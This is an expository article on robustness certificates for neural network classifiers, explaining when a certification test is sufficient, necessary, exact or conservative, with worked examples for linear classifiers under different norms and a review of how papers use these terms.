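# Exact and conservative robustness certificates for neural networks: when a certificate is sufficient, necessary or both

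## What a robustness certificate is, and when it is sufficient, necessary or exact

A robustness certificate is a computed guarantee about a classifier, a program that assigns inputs such as photographs or emails to classes. It guarantees that no change to a given input within a given distance alters the class the classifier picks.

Neural networks made such guarantees desirable because an attacker can often change how a network classifies an image by altering it so slightly that no person would notice. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering these adversarial examples in neural networks. It also points out that networks are already used for security tasks, such as detecting spam, intrusions and malware, where attackers have a motive to look for adversarial examples.

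With some methods, the absence of a certificate proves that an adversarial example lies within the stated distance, but with most methods that scale to large networks it proves nothing. The terms sufficient, necessary, exact and conservative describe this difference.

### Scores, distances and the boundary

An input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is where the predicted class changes. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) defines it as the set of points where two classes have equal scores, but only ties for the highest score matter for the prediction.

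A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in x, and the perturbed input is x + δ. Its size depends on the choice of norm:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The perturbation (3, −4) has ℓ1 norm 7, ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4. In an image, an ℓ2 perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel by 255, the whole brightness range, or a thousand pixels by 8 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

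The perturbation ball of radius r around x contains every input whose distance from x is at most r. In two dimensions it is a diamond under the ℓ1 norm, a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞. At equal radius the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so a guarantee for the ℓ∞ ball also covers the other two, but a guarantee for either of those need not cover the ℓ∞ ball. A robustness claim therefore has to state the norm as well as the radius.

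### Robustness at a radius

Let y be the class that the classifier picks at x. The classifier is robust at x at radius r if y keeps the strictly highest score throughout the ball:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, and every other class j: f_y(x′) > f_j(x′).

An adversarial example is a point in the ball that receives a different class from x, and a single one refutes robustness. A tie counts as a different class. The robust radius R(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point with a different class. Because a neural network's scores vary continuously, the network is robust at radius r exactly when r < R(x). Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, calls this quantity the robustness margin and obtains it by taking the smallest perturbation at which each rival class's score equals the score of x's class, then the minimum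 over the rivals.

In a one-dimensional example, the input is a single number x, and the classifier scores class A as 6 + x and class B as x². It picks A where 6 + x > x², which is the interval between −2 and 3, and the decision boundary consists of those two endpoints. At x = 1 the scores are 7 and 1, so the classifier picks A. The nearer boundary point is 3, at distance 2, so the robust radius is 2. The classifier is robust at radius 1.9 but not at radius 2, because the two scores are equal at x = 3.

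Papers differ in how they treat ties between classes. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires the desired class to score strictly higher than the others, so a tie is a violation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that the original class have the maximum score, so a tie is safe. Cohen and colleagues leave the behaviour at ties undefined and state their guarantee for perturbations strictly smaller than the radius. These differences affect only the single value r = R(x), and they explain why one paper writes < where another writes ≤.

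The definition of robustness does not depend on the true class, so a classifier that answers "cat" to every image is robust at every input and every radius, even though most of its answers are wrong. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), a method for training networks towards larger certified radii, instead defines the robust radius as zero whenever the classifier gets x wrong. Failures at a given radius can then be split into inputs that the classifier gets wrong and inputs that it gets right but not robustly at that radius. Keeping robustness separate from correctness lets one examine the robustness of a prediction without knowing the right answer, which is usually unknown once a classifier is in service. On a test set, where the right answers are available, certified accuracy combines the two by measuring the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and for which there is a certificate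 at the stated radius.

One way to test a network's robustness is to search the ball for an adversarial example, usually by following the slope of the scores. Such a search, called an attack, tries only finitely many of the ball's infinitely many points, so a stronger attack may find an adversarial example that it missed. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) reports that stronger attacks later broke most of the empirical defences in the literature. Researchers therefore began to look for arguments that cover the whole ball.

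### A test that certifies or declines

Let C(f, x, r) be a test that takes the scores f, an input x and a radius r, and either certifies or declines. A certificate is its positive result. Four words describe such a test:

- Sufficient, or sound: if C(f, x, r) certifies, then the classifier is robust at x at radius r.
- Necessary, or complete: if the classifier is robust at x at radius r, then C(f, x, r) certifies.
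- Exact: sufficient and necessary, so that the test certifies if and only if the classifier is robust.
- Conservative: sufficient but not necessary.

The first two implications are converses, and neither implies the other. Each rules out one of the four possible cases.

| | The test certifies | The test declines |
|---|---|---|
| Robust at radius r | Correct certificate | Missed certificate. Empty if the test is necessary |
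| Not robust at radius r | False certificate. Empty if the test is sufficient | Correct refusal |

Sufficiency and necessity are each easy to achieve alone. A test that never certifies any input is sufficient because it issues no false certificates, while one that certifies every input is necessary because it misses no robust input. Both tests are useless, but the second is more harmful because it certifies classifiers that an attacker can fool. The literature therefore treats sufficiency as a requirement. Leino writes that a valid certification procedure must be sound but need not be complete.

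A common test uses a lower and an upper bound on each class's score that hold everywhere in the ball. It certifies if the lower bound for the predicted class y exceeds the upper bound for every other class. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalizes neural networks in the proof language Lean, states as a theorem that this condition guarantees an unchanged prediction. At every point in the ball, the score of y is at least its lower bound, and every other class's score is at most its own upper bound, which is smaller than y's lower bound. So y has the highest score throughout the ball.

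The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The lowest score of y and the highest score of a rival may occur at different points of the ball, but the test compares them as if they occurred at the same point. In the one-dimensional example, within radius r of x = 1, the score of A is at least 7 − r and the score of B is at most (1 + r)². The test certifies when 7 − r > (1 + r)², which holds for r up to about 1.37. But A reaches its minimum at the left end of the interval and B reaches its maximum at the right end. No single input has both scores, and the true robust radius is 2.

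Two other tests are useful for comparison. The first looks for a boundary point in both directions and certifies if and only if there is none within r, so it is exact. The second is a one-sided attack that searches only inputs smaller than 1 and certifies if it finds no change of class.

| Radius around x = 1 | Robust? | Score bounds | Search to the left only | Check of both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
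| 1 | Yes | Certifies | Certifies | Certifies |
| 1.5 | Yes | Declines | Certifies | Certifies |
| 2.5 | No | Declines | Certifies | Declines |

At radius 1.5, the score-bound test gives no certificate, although one would be correct. At radius 2.5, the leftward search gives a false certificate, because the ball contains the input 3.5, which belongs to class B.

One can state the same properties as inequalities between two radii. Let the certified radius CR(x) be the largest radius at which the test certifies, or strictly speaking the supremum of those radii. Then:

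- a sufficient test has CR(x) ≤ R(x), at every input;
- a necessary test has CR(x) ≥ R(x), at every input;
- an exact test has CR(x) = R(x), at every input.

In the example, the robust radius is 2, and the certified radii are 1.37 for the score bounds, 3 for the leftward search and 2 for the exact test. Zhai and colleagues include the first inequality in their definition of "certified radius". *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) calls the lower bound itself the certificate, so a certificate is a number rather than a positive answer. The choice makes little difference, because each form can be derived from the other.

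The translation assumes that a test which certifies at some radius also certifies at all smaller ones. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) proves that the margin obtained from interval bounds, the simplest kind of score bound, changes monotonically with the radius for feedforward networks with activations such as ReLU, the function max(0, z). Other tests may not satisfy the assumption. This matters only for necessity, because a test could certify at the largest possible radius, fail to certify at half that radius, and still satisfy the second inequality. Sufficiency is unaffected, since robustness at a radius implies robustness at every smaller radius, whatever the test returns there.

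Bisection turns a yes-or-no test into a radius. It starts with one radius that the test certified and a larger one that it did not certify, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and replaces one of the two radii according to the result. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) does this with a conservative test and returns the smaller of the final two radii. Stopping early can make the returned radius smaller, but the guarantee still holds because the test certified that radius.

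### Surviving an attack is a necessary condition

The leftward search is oversimplified, but the same logic applies to every attack. If the classifier is robust at radius r, the ball contains no adversarial example, so no search can find one. Surviving an attack is therefore necessary for robustness, but it isn't sufficient, because the search may have looked in the wrong place. In verification terms, Szász and colleagues describe a heuristic search as complete but not sound when it is treated as a test that returns "true" if it finds nothing. They add that this holds only if the search runs on the network as deployed, since rounding can make the running program differ from its mathematical description.

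An attack that succeeds at distance s shows that the robust radius is at most s, and a sufficient certificate at radius r shows that it is more than r. Failed attacks do not raise this lower bound, no matter how many are tried.

Soundness is sometimes confused with passing a comparison against attacks. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which concerns models that predict numbers instead of classes, calls an input sound if its certified radius is no larger than the smallest radius at which a standard gradient attack succeeded. By this test, 98 of the 100 inputs are sound. But a false certificate can also pass, if its radius lies above the true robust radius and below the attack's. For 18 of the inputs, the attack reached its search limit of 5 pixels without success. The paper calls these "definitively sound", but a failed attack does not prove robustness at any radius.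 The two inputs that failed the comparison are more informative, because the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, and one such success is enough to refute a certificate.

### Exact for what?

Exactness can be a property of one input, a family of classifiers or a method, and these are easy to confuse.

If the input in the score-bound test moves from 1 to 0, the test certifies when 6 − r > r², that is, for every r below 2. The nearest boundary point is −2, so the robust radius is also 2 and the test is exact at this input. It is exact because A reaches its minimum and B its maximum at the same point, the left end of the ball. The same holds for every input between −2 and 0, but the test is conservative between 0 and 3, so a demonstration at one chosen input could give the wrong impression of the method.

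For a fixed radius, Leino compares the set of all inputs at which the classifier is robust (the robust region) with the set of all inputs that the test certifies (the certified region). The test is sound if the certified region lies inside the robust region, and exact if the two coincide. At radius 1.5, the robust region within class A runs from −0.5 to 1.5, but the certified region runs only from −0.5 to about 0.80, so the test fails to certify the robust inputs between about 0.80 and 1.5.

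A test can also be exact for a whole family of classifiers. For two-class linear classifiers, the distance from the input to the boundary is an exact ℓ2 certificate at every input. For other classifiers, a semidefinite relaxation replaces the hard search for the nearest adversarial example with an easier optimization problem whose answer never exceeds the true distance. Zhang studies this relaxation on ReLU networks, which consist of linear layers with the function max(0, z) between them. For a restricted version of the attack problem, the certificate is exact under certain conditions when the network has a single hidden layer, and it is usually conservative when there are several. A claim that the method is exact or conservative should therefore specify the networks.

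An exact method gives the right answer for every classifier in its stated scope, at every input and radius, provided that it finishes. Meng and colleagues want a verifier to be sound, complete and able to terminate in reasonable time, but observe that researchers usually give up one of these properties in practice because the problem is NP-hard. If an exact method runs with a time limit and a timeout counts as a decline, the result is a conservative test. It is still sufficient, but it is no longer necessary, because it may run out of time and decline at a robust input.

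The score-bound test was conservative at x = 1 because of how the scores behave, not because of where the boundary lies. If A instead has the score min(x + 2, 3 − x) and B has the constant score 0, every prediction stays the same. Inside A's interval, its score is now the distance to the nearest boundary point and falls by at most r within radius r. With these scores, the same test is exact at every input.

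Leino uses this possibility to define completeness. A certification procedure is complete on a class of functions if every decision boundary that the class can express has at least one implementation for which the certified and robust regions coincide. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can make the two regions coincide for every implementation. Leino proves that certification by Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the scores can change, is complete on the class of Lipschitz functions. It is not complete on piecewise-linear networks, which include ReLU networks. Completeness guarantees that some function with a given decision boundary has an exact certificate, but not that a network that has already been trained has one.

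### How authors use the words

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) defines a certificate as exact when it is both sufficient and necessary to claim robustness, and conservative when it is only sufficient. A certificate is always sufficient. Cohen and colleagues match these terms with those of formal verification, where exact methods are "complete" and conservative ones are "sound but incomplete".

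The two accounts agree only because both assume soundness. "Complete" here means "sound and complete", whereas the verification literature treats the two properties as separate. Taken literally, completeness alone would admit any attack, including the leftward search.

Under Zhang's stricter definition, an exact certificate must give a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation and also supply a perturbation that attains the bound. A bound alone may equal the robust radius without anyone being able to tell. Given the perturbation, one can evaluate the classifier at that single point and confirm that the class changes or ties there, which shows that the robust radius is no larger than the bound. If the bound is also sound, it equals the robust radius.

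Definitions of completeness differ for verifiers that can return "unknown". Szász and colleagues, whose verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown", define completeness as returning "true" whenever the property is true. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* requires that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that every "violated" be correct. The second definition is slightly stronger because it rules out "unknown" for inputs that are not robust, while the first allows it.

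Other usages conflict outright, or nearly so:

- Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, divide methods into "exact" and "sufficient", and describe the latter as conservative. A reader could infer that exact methods are not sufficient. They are; the division is between methods that are sufficient and necessary and methods that are sufficient only.
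- *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) contrasts "exact" methods with statistical ones that rely on sampling. Its exact methods include interval bounds and linear relaxations, which are conservative in the sense of Lee and colleagues.
- Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, keep exact and conservative in their usual senses and add a third kind, approximate. An approximate certificate comes from random sampling and is sound with a high stated probability, not with certainty. Randomized smoothing, which predicts the class that a network most often returns when one adds random noise to the input, is their example.

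A bound is "tight" if it is the best obtainable from the information a method uses, but a tight bound need not be exact for the particular classifier.

### A conservative test declines and does not accuse

A wrong description of conservative methods recurs in the literature. Yang and colleagues write that such methods "might mistakenly flag" a safe input as vulnerable to adversarial examples. Kao, Ko and Lu (2020) go further in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, writing that conservative methods are guaranteed to find adversarial examples if they exist but might judge a safe input to be adversarial, a "false positive".

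At x = 1 and radius 1.5, the score-bound test computes a lower bound of 5.5 for A and an upper bound of 6.25 for B, so the inequality it needs fails. The test therefore issues no certificate, even though no adversarial example exists. Cohen and colleagues describe this accurately when they write that conservative methods either certify or decline, and may decline even when no harmful perturbation exists. The other half of the description by Kao and colleagues is also wrong, because computing a bound is not a search and produces no adversarial examples. The test is guaranteed never to certify when an adversarial example exists.

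The term "false positive" is ambiguous because "positive" can mean either an alarm or a certificate. A robust input without a certificate is a false positive in the first sense and a false negative in the second. Meng and colleagues use both conventions on one page, calling the acceptance of a safe network a true positive and the acceptance of an unsafe one a false negative. The terms "false certificate" and "missed certificate" avoid this ambiguity.

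People probably speak of certificates flagging safe inputs because some software gives only two answers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes solvers that compute a set containing every output the network can reach from the ball, and that return "violated" when this set extends beyond the permitted outputs. The set may also include outputs the network cannot reach, so the property may still hold. Such a solver can flag safe inputs, but only because it returns "violated" when its calculation supports only "not proved".

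The standard solution is now to allow a third answer for inconclusive results. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) returns 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for an input in the ball that receives a different class, and 0 when the result is inconclusive. The annual competition for verification tools also scores inconclusive results differently from incorrect ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, scores nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A tool that reported every failed bound as a violation could not produce one at x = 1 and radius 1.5.

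## Computing the exact ℓ2 certificate of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, one short formula gives the exact ℓ2 certificate at every input. With two classes, such a classifier multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total:

f(x) = sign(s(x)), where s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Here w is the weight vector and b is the bias. The score s(x) is the difference between the two classes' scores, so the classes tie when s(x) = 0. The inputs where they tie form the decision boundary, which is a line when the input has two numbers, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane in general.

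The robust radius is the straight-line distance from x to this boundary:

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

Lee and colleagues use this distance as their example of an exact certificate. The formula applies only if at least one weight is nonzero. If all the weights are zero, the score equals b everywhere, so no perturbation changes the prediction and the robust radius is infinite.

The division by ‖w‖₂ is needed because multiplying a score by a positive constant changes its size but not the classifier. For example, 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 20 is ten times 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, so the two scores have the same sign at every input. The norm of the weights is also ten times larger, so R is the same for both. A high score alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

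### Both halves of the proof

Suppose that s(x) is positive. (If it is negative, reverse the signs of w and b, which only swaps the names of the two classes.) A perturbation δ then changes the score by the same amount wherever it starts:

s(x + δ) = s(x) + w·δ.

What remains is to find how negative w·δ can become when ‖δ‖₂ is at most r. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the limit:

w·δ ≥ −‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂.

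For a nonzero δ, this follows from expanding the squared length of the vector ‖w‖₂δ + ‖δ‖₂w. Since a squared length cannot be negative, 2‖w‖₂²‖δ‖₂² + 2‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂(w·δ) ≥ 0. Dividing by 2‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ and rearranging gives w·δ ≥ −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. The two sides are equal only when the vector is zero, which happens when δ points in the opposite direction to w.

**Sufficiency.** Let r < R, and take any δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r. Then

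s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − ‖w‖₂ r > s(x) − ‖w‖₂ R = 0.

The score stays positive throughout the ball, so the classifier is robust at radius r.

**Necessity.** Let r ≥ R. The perturbation

δ* = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₂²) w

points straight against the weights and has norm s(x)/‖w‖₂ = R, so it lies in the ball. It changes the score by −s(x), which gives s(x + δ*) = 0. The ball contains a tie, and the classifier is not robust at radius r. Robustness at r therefore implies r < R.

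Together, the two halves show that the test "certify if and only if r < R" is exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built the *DeepFool* attack on this formula, treating δ* as the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary. A lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the same distance and perturbation.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, present "exact" certificates for linear classifiers, but their written proofs stop after the Cauchy–Schwarz step and so establish only sufficiency. The certificates are nevertheless exact, because a perturbation directly against the weights attains the bound. Cohen and colleagues prove necessity by constructing, for every r > R, a perturbation of norm r that reaches the other class. They also show that randomized smoothing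 leaves both a linear classifier and this radius unchanged.

### A worked example

Take the classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and the input (0.5, 0.75).

- The score is 1.5 + 3 − 2 = 2.5.
- The norm of the weights is √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The robust radius is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.
- The perturbation δ* is −(2.5/25)(3, 4) = (−0.3, −0.4), which leads to the boundary point (0.2, 0.35). The score there is 0.6 + 1.4 − 2 = 0.

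An attacker who changes only x₁ lowers the score by 3 per unit of distance and must move 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Changing only x₂ lowers the score by 4 per unit, so the distance is 0.625. Moving in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), opposite the weight vector, lowers it by 5 per unit, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no direction lowers it faster.

At radius 0.4, the lowest score in the ball is 2.5 − 5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the classifier is robust. At radius 0.55, the lowest score is −0.25, at the point (0.17, 0.31), which is an adversarial example.

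These calculations assume exact arithmetic; a computer that rounds can return an R that is slightly too large.

### At distance exactly R

The point (0.2, 0.35) is at distance exactly 0.5 and has a score of zero, so whether the classifier is robust at radius 0.5 depends on how it classifies a score of zero. This rule doesn't affect R or the prediction on the open ball, which contains the points at distance less than R, but it can change the prediction on the closed ball, which also includes the points at distance exactly R.

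| Rule at score zero | Same prediction on the closed ball of radius R? | Robust at radius r exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as a change (the rule used here) | No | r < R |
| The tie goes to the class of x | Yes | r ≤ R |
| The tie always goes to the positive class | Yes if s(x) > 0, no if s(x) < 0 | r ≤ R if s(x) > 0, r < R if s(x) < 0 |

Many programs implicitly assign ties to the positive class by testing "score ≥ 0". If two inputs lie at the same distance on opposite sides of the boundary, the guarantee then covers perturbations of exactly that size for the positive input but not for the negative one.

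Under the middle rule there is no nearest adversarial example, because points of the other class lie beyond the boundary, at distances arbitrarily close to R but never at R itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, avoids this problem by defining the robust radius as an infimum, the greatest lower bound on the norms of class-changing perturbations. That definition gives R under all three rules.

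Cohen and colleagues leave ties undefined, so their results do not cover distance R itself. Jin and colleagues cite these results as proof that the radius is sound and complete, but they use a slightly different definition, in which a radius is sound if the prediction is constant on the closed ball and complete if every larger ball contains a change of class. If a tie counts as a change, no radius is both sound and complete for a linear classifier. R is not sound, because the closed ball of radius R has a tie on its boundary. A smaller radius is not complete, because balls with radii between it and R contain no change.

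*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) contains a similar mismatch. Hein and Andriushchenko look for the smallest perturbation at which a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one, so a tie counts as a success for the attacker. But their main theorem guarantees that the decision does not change on a closed ball. For a linear classifier, that ball reaches the decision boundary, where the classes tie, so the theorem holds only if ties go to the original class.

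Ties are also why attack programs step past the boundary. DeepFool multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02. In the example, this gives a perturbation of norm 0.51 and moves the input to (0.194, 0.342), where the score is −0.05.

The endpoint is easier to handle when distance takes only discrete values. If distance is the number of input entries the attacker changes, there is a largest number of changes for which the guarantee holds, and Lee and colleagues include that number in their guarantee.

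### The wrong norm gives a sufficient test or a necessary one

Suppose that someone divides by the wrong norm of the weights. For every w,

max |wᵢ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁,

because the sum of the squares is at least the largest square and at most the square of the summed absolute values. A denominator that is too large gives a radius that is too small, and the reverse. In the example the three norms are 4, 5 and 7, and the three radii are 0.625, 0.5 and about 0.357.

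| Radius r | Robust in ℓ2? | Divide by ‖w‖₁ = 7 | Divide by ‖w‖₂ = 5 | Divide by max \|wᵢ\| = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | Certifies | Certifies | Certifies |
| 0.4 | Yes | Declines | Certifies | Certifies |
| 0.55 | No | Declines | Declines | Certifies |
| 0.7 | No | Declines | Declines | Declines |

Dividing the score by 7 gives a test that is sufficient but not necessary, since it fails to certify a radius of 0.4 even though the lowest score in that ball is 0.5. If we divide by 4 instead, the test is necessary but not sufficient. It certifies a radius of 0.55 even though that ball contains (0.17, 0.31), which has the other class, so passing this test does not guarantee robustness.

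A necessary test passes every robust input, so this test's negative result at 0.7 means the classifier is not robust there. With only the two faulty tests, one could still conclude that the robust radius lies between 0.357 and 0.625.

The error from using ‖w‖₁ or the largest weight magnitude instead of ‖w‖₂ depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If only one weight is nonzero, all three norms agree and all three tests are exact. If d weights all have the same magnitude, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂, and ‖w‖₂ is √d times the largest weight magnitude. For the 28 × 28 images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, d is 784 and √d is 28. The sufficient radius could then be 1/28 of the exact radius, and the necessary radius could be 28 times the exact radius.

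Any upper bound on ‖w‖₂ gives a sufficient test, and such bounds also arise when a linear classifier is applied in stages. Steunou and colleagues study a classifier that compresses an image with a linear map W and then applies weights u to the result. The score is u·(Wx) + b, so the weights on the original input are Wᵀu, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The exact radius therefore has ‖Wᵀu‖₂ in its denominator. They also bound this norm by ‖u‖₂ times the spectral norm of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

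The example can also be written in this form, with W turning (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, 4x₂) and u = (1, 1) adding the two results. The spectral norm of W is 4 and ‖u‖₂ is √2, so their product is about 5.66, while the true norm is 5. Bounding each stage separately gives a radius of about 0.442, which is sufficient but not exact. The radius is smaller than the exact one because W stretches x₂ the most, while u weighs both results equally.

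Steunou and colleagues use the bound to argue that a sparser W, one with more zero entries, enlarges the certified radius. They acknowledge that this holds only if the score stays the same, since a sparser W may also lower the score, and the radius depends on both.

### The same numbers are exact in other norms

The exact robust radius is 0.357 for ℓ∞ perturbations and 0.625 for ℓ1 perturbations, but neither value is correct for ℓ2.

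Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every input number by up to r. The score falls most when each number moves by the full r against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by r(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = r‖w‖₁. Under the ℓ1 norm, the absolute changes to the input numbers may add up to at most r. The score falls most when the attacker changes only the number whose weight is largest in absolute value, which lowers the score by r max |wᵢ|. For each norm, the radius is the value of r at which the fall equals the score.

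| Norm of the perturbation | Norm of the weights | Exact radius at (0.5, 0.75) | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ = 7 | about 0.357 | about (0.143, 0.393) |
| ℓ2 | ‖w‖₂ = 5 | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.35) |
| ℓ1 | max \|wᵢ\| = 4 | 0.625 | (0.5, 0.125) |

The denominator of the distance formula uses the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, prove the formula for all of these norms. Their proof has the same structure as the ℓ2 proof, with Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. The inequality gives sufficiency, and a perturbation that makes its two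 sides equal gives necessity.

The ℓ∞ radius is a sufficient ℓ2 certificate because the ℓ2 disc lies inside the ℓ∞ square of equal radius. Certifying the square isn't necessary, because the boundary can cut one of its corners without touching the disc. This happens at radius 0.4, where the corner (0.1, 0.35) has a score of −0.3 and belongs to the other class, but its ℓ2 distance from the input is about 0.57.

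The ℓ1 diamond lies inside the disc, so robustness in ℓ1 is necessary for robustness in ℓ2 but not sufficient. At r = 0.55 the adversarial example (0.17, 0.31) is in the disc but outside the diamond, because its ℓ1 distance from the input is 0.33 + 0.44 = 0.77.

Converting an exact certificate from one norm to another usually gives a conservative one. In d dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball of radius t fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius t√d, so with two inputs, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. The exact ℓ∞ radius is about 0.357. The loss is small because the weights 3 and 4 are nearly equal, and would vanish if they were equal. If one weight were zero, the converted radius would be too small by a factor of √2.

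### An attack that settles the question

Surviving an attack does not normally prove robustness. Linear classifiers are an exception, provided that the attack is the right one.

*From Approximation to Emergence* derives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step ℓ∞ attack, by replacing the loss with a linear approximation near x. The attack moves every input coordinate by r in the direction that increases the approximation. For a neural network, the approximation can be poor at distance r, so a failed attack does not prove robustness. A linear classifier's score is already linear, so if the loss rises whenever the score of the predicted class falls, the attack finds a point with the lowest score in the ℓ∞ ball of radius r around x. If the predicted class is unchanged at that point, it is unchanged throughout the ball.

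In the example, the attack at r = 0.35 reaches (0.15, 0.4), where the score is 0.05, and this one evaluation proves robustness at that radius. At r = 0.36 it reaches (0.14, 0.39), where the score is −0.02, so the prediction changes. The attack is therefore an exact ℓ∞ test for two-class linear classifiers, though it relies on Hölder's inequality to prove that no other point in the ball scores lower.

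### Several classes

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a list of weights wⱼ and a bias bⱼ for each class j, and picks the class with the highest score fⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + bⱼ. Let y be the predicted class. The difference between the scores of y and a rival j is itself a two-class linear score, with weights w_y − wⱼ. The distance to the boundary between them is the score gap divided by the norm of those weights, and the robust radius is the smallest of these distances:

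R = min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂.

Both halves of the two-class proof extend to multiple classes. If r is less than the distance to every rival, the two-class argument applies to each rival, so y keeps the strictly highest score throughout the ball. If r is at least as large as the distance to some rival, the ball contains a point where that rival's score equals that of y. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region where y has the highest score as a polyhedron, and R is the distance from x to its nearest face. A rival whose weights equal those of y never ties with y, so the minimum excludes it.

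A three-class linear classifier with weight vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−1, 0) and no biases gives the input (1, 0.25) scores of 3, 1 and −1, so it picks class 1.

| Rival | Score gap | Difference of weights | Its norm | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 2 | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.4 |
| Class 3 | 4 | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |

The robust radius is 0.4. The nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.57), where classes 1 and 2 both score 2.28 and class 3 scores −0.76.

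If a linear classifier has no biases, every boundary passes through the origin, so the nearest boundary is the one at the smallest angle to the input. *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses this description for support vector machines, a family of classifiers that includes linear ones. In the example, the angles are about 23 and 76 degrees.

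A cruder method bounds the sensitivity of each score separately. Within distance r, the score of class 1 falls by at most 3r and the score of class 2 rises by at most 4r, so the gap of 2 stays positive as long as 7r < 2. This gives a radius of 2/7, or about 0.286. In general, this method divides the gap by ‖w_y‖₂ + ‖wⱼ‖₂, which is never smaller than ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that small individual sensitivities imply a small sensitivity of the difference, but the converse fails because two scores can change quickly together while their difference changes little.

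The separate bounds are another form of the previous section's score-bound test and are conservative for the same reason. At r = 0.3, class 1 has its lowest score, 2.1, at (0.7, 0.25), while class 2 has its highest, 2.2, at (1, 0.55). Because 2.1 is less than 2.2, the test does not certify this radius, even though class 1 outscores class 2 by at least 0.5 at every input in the ball.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a certificate that uses a single number, K, for the whole list of scores. K is the largest possible ratio of the change in the list of scores to the change in the input, both measured in ℓ2. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2 K per unit of distance the input moves, so a gap of m between the top score and the runner-up certifies every radius below m/(√2 K). In the example, K is 4 and the radius is about 0.354, which is larger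 than the separate bounds give but smaller than 0.4.

Neither conservative method is always better than the other, as one can see by adding a fourth class to the example.

| Classes | Exact radius | Separate sensitivities | One constant for all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| Plus weights (2.9, 0) | 0.4 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Plus weights (−100, 0) | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.014 |

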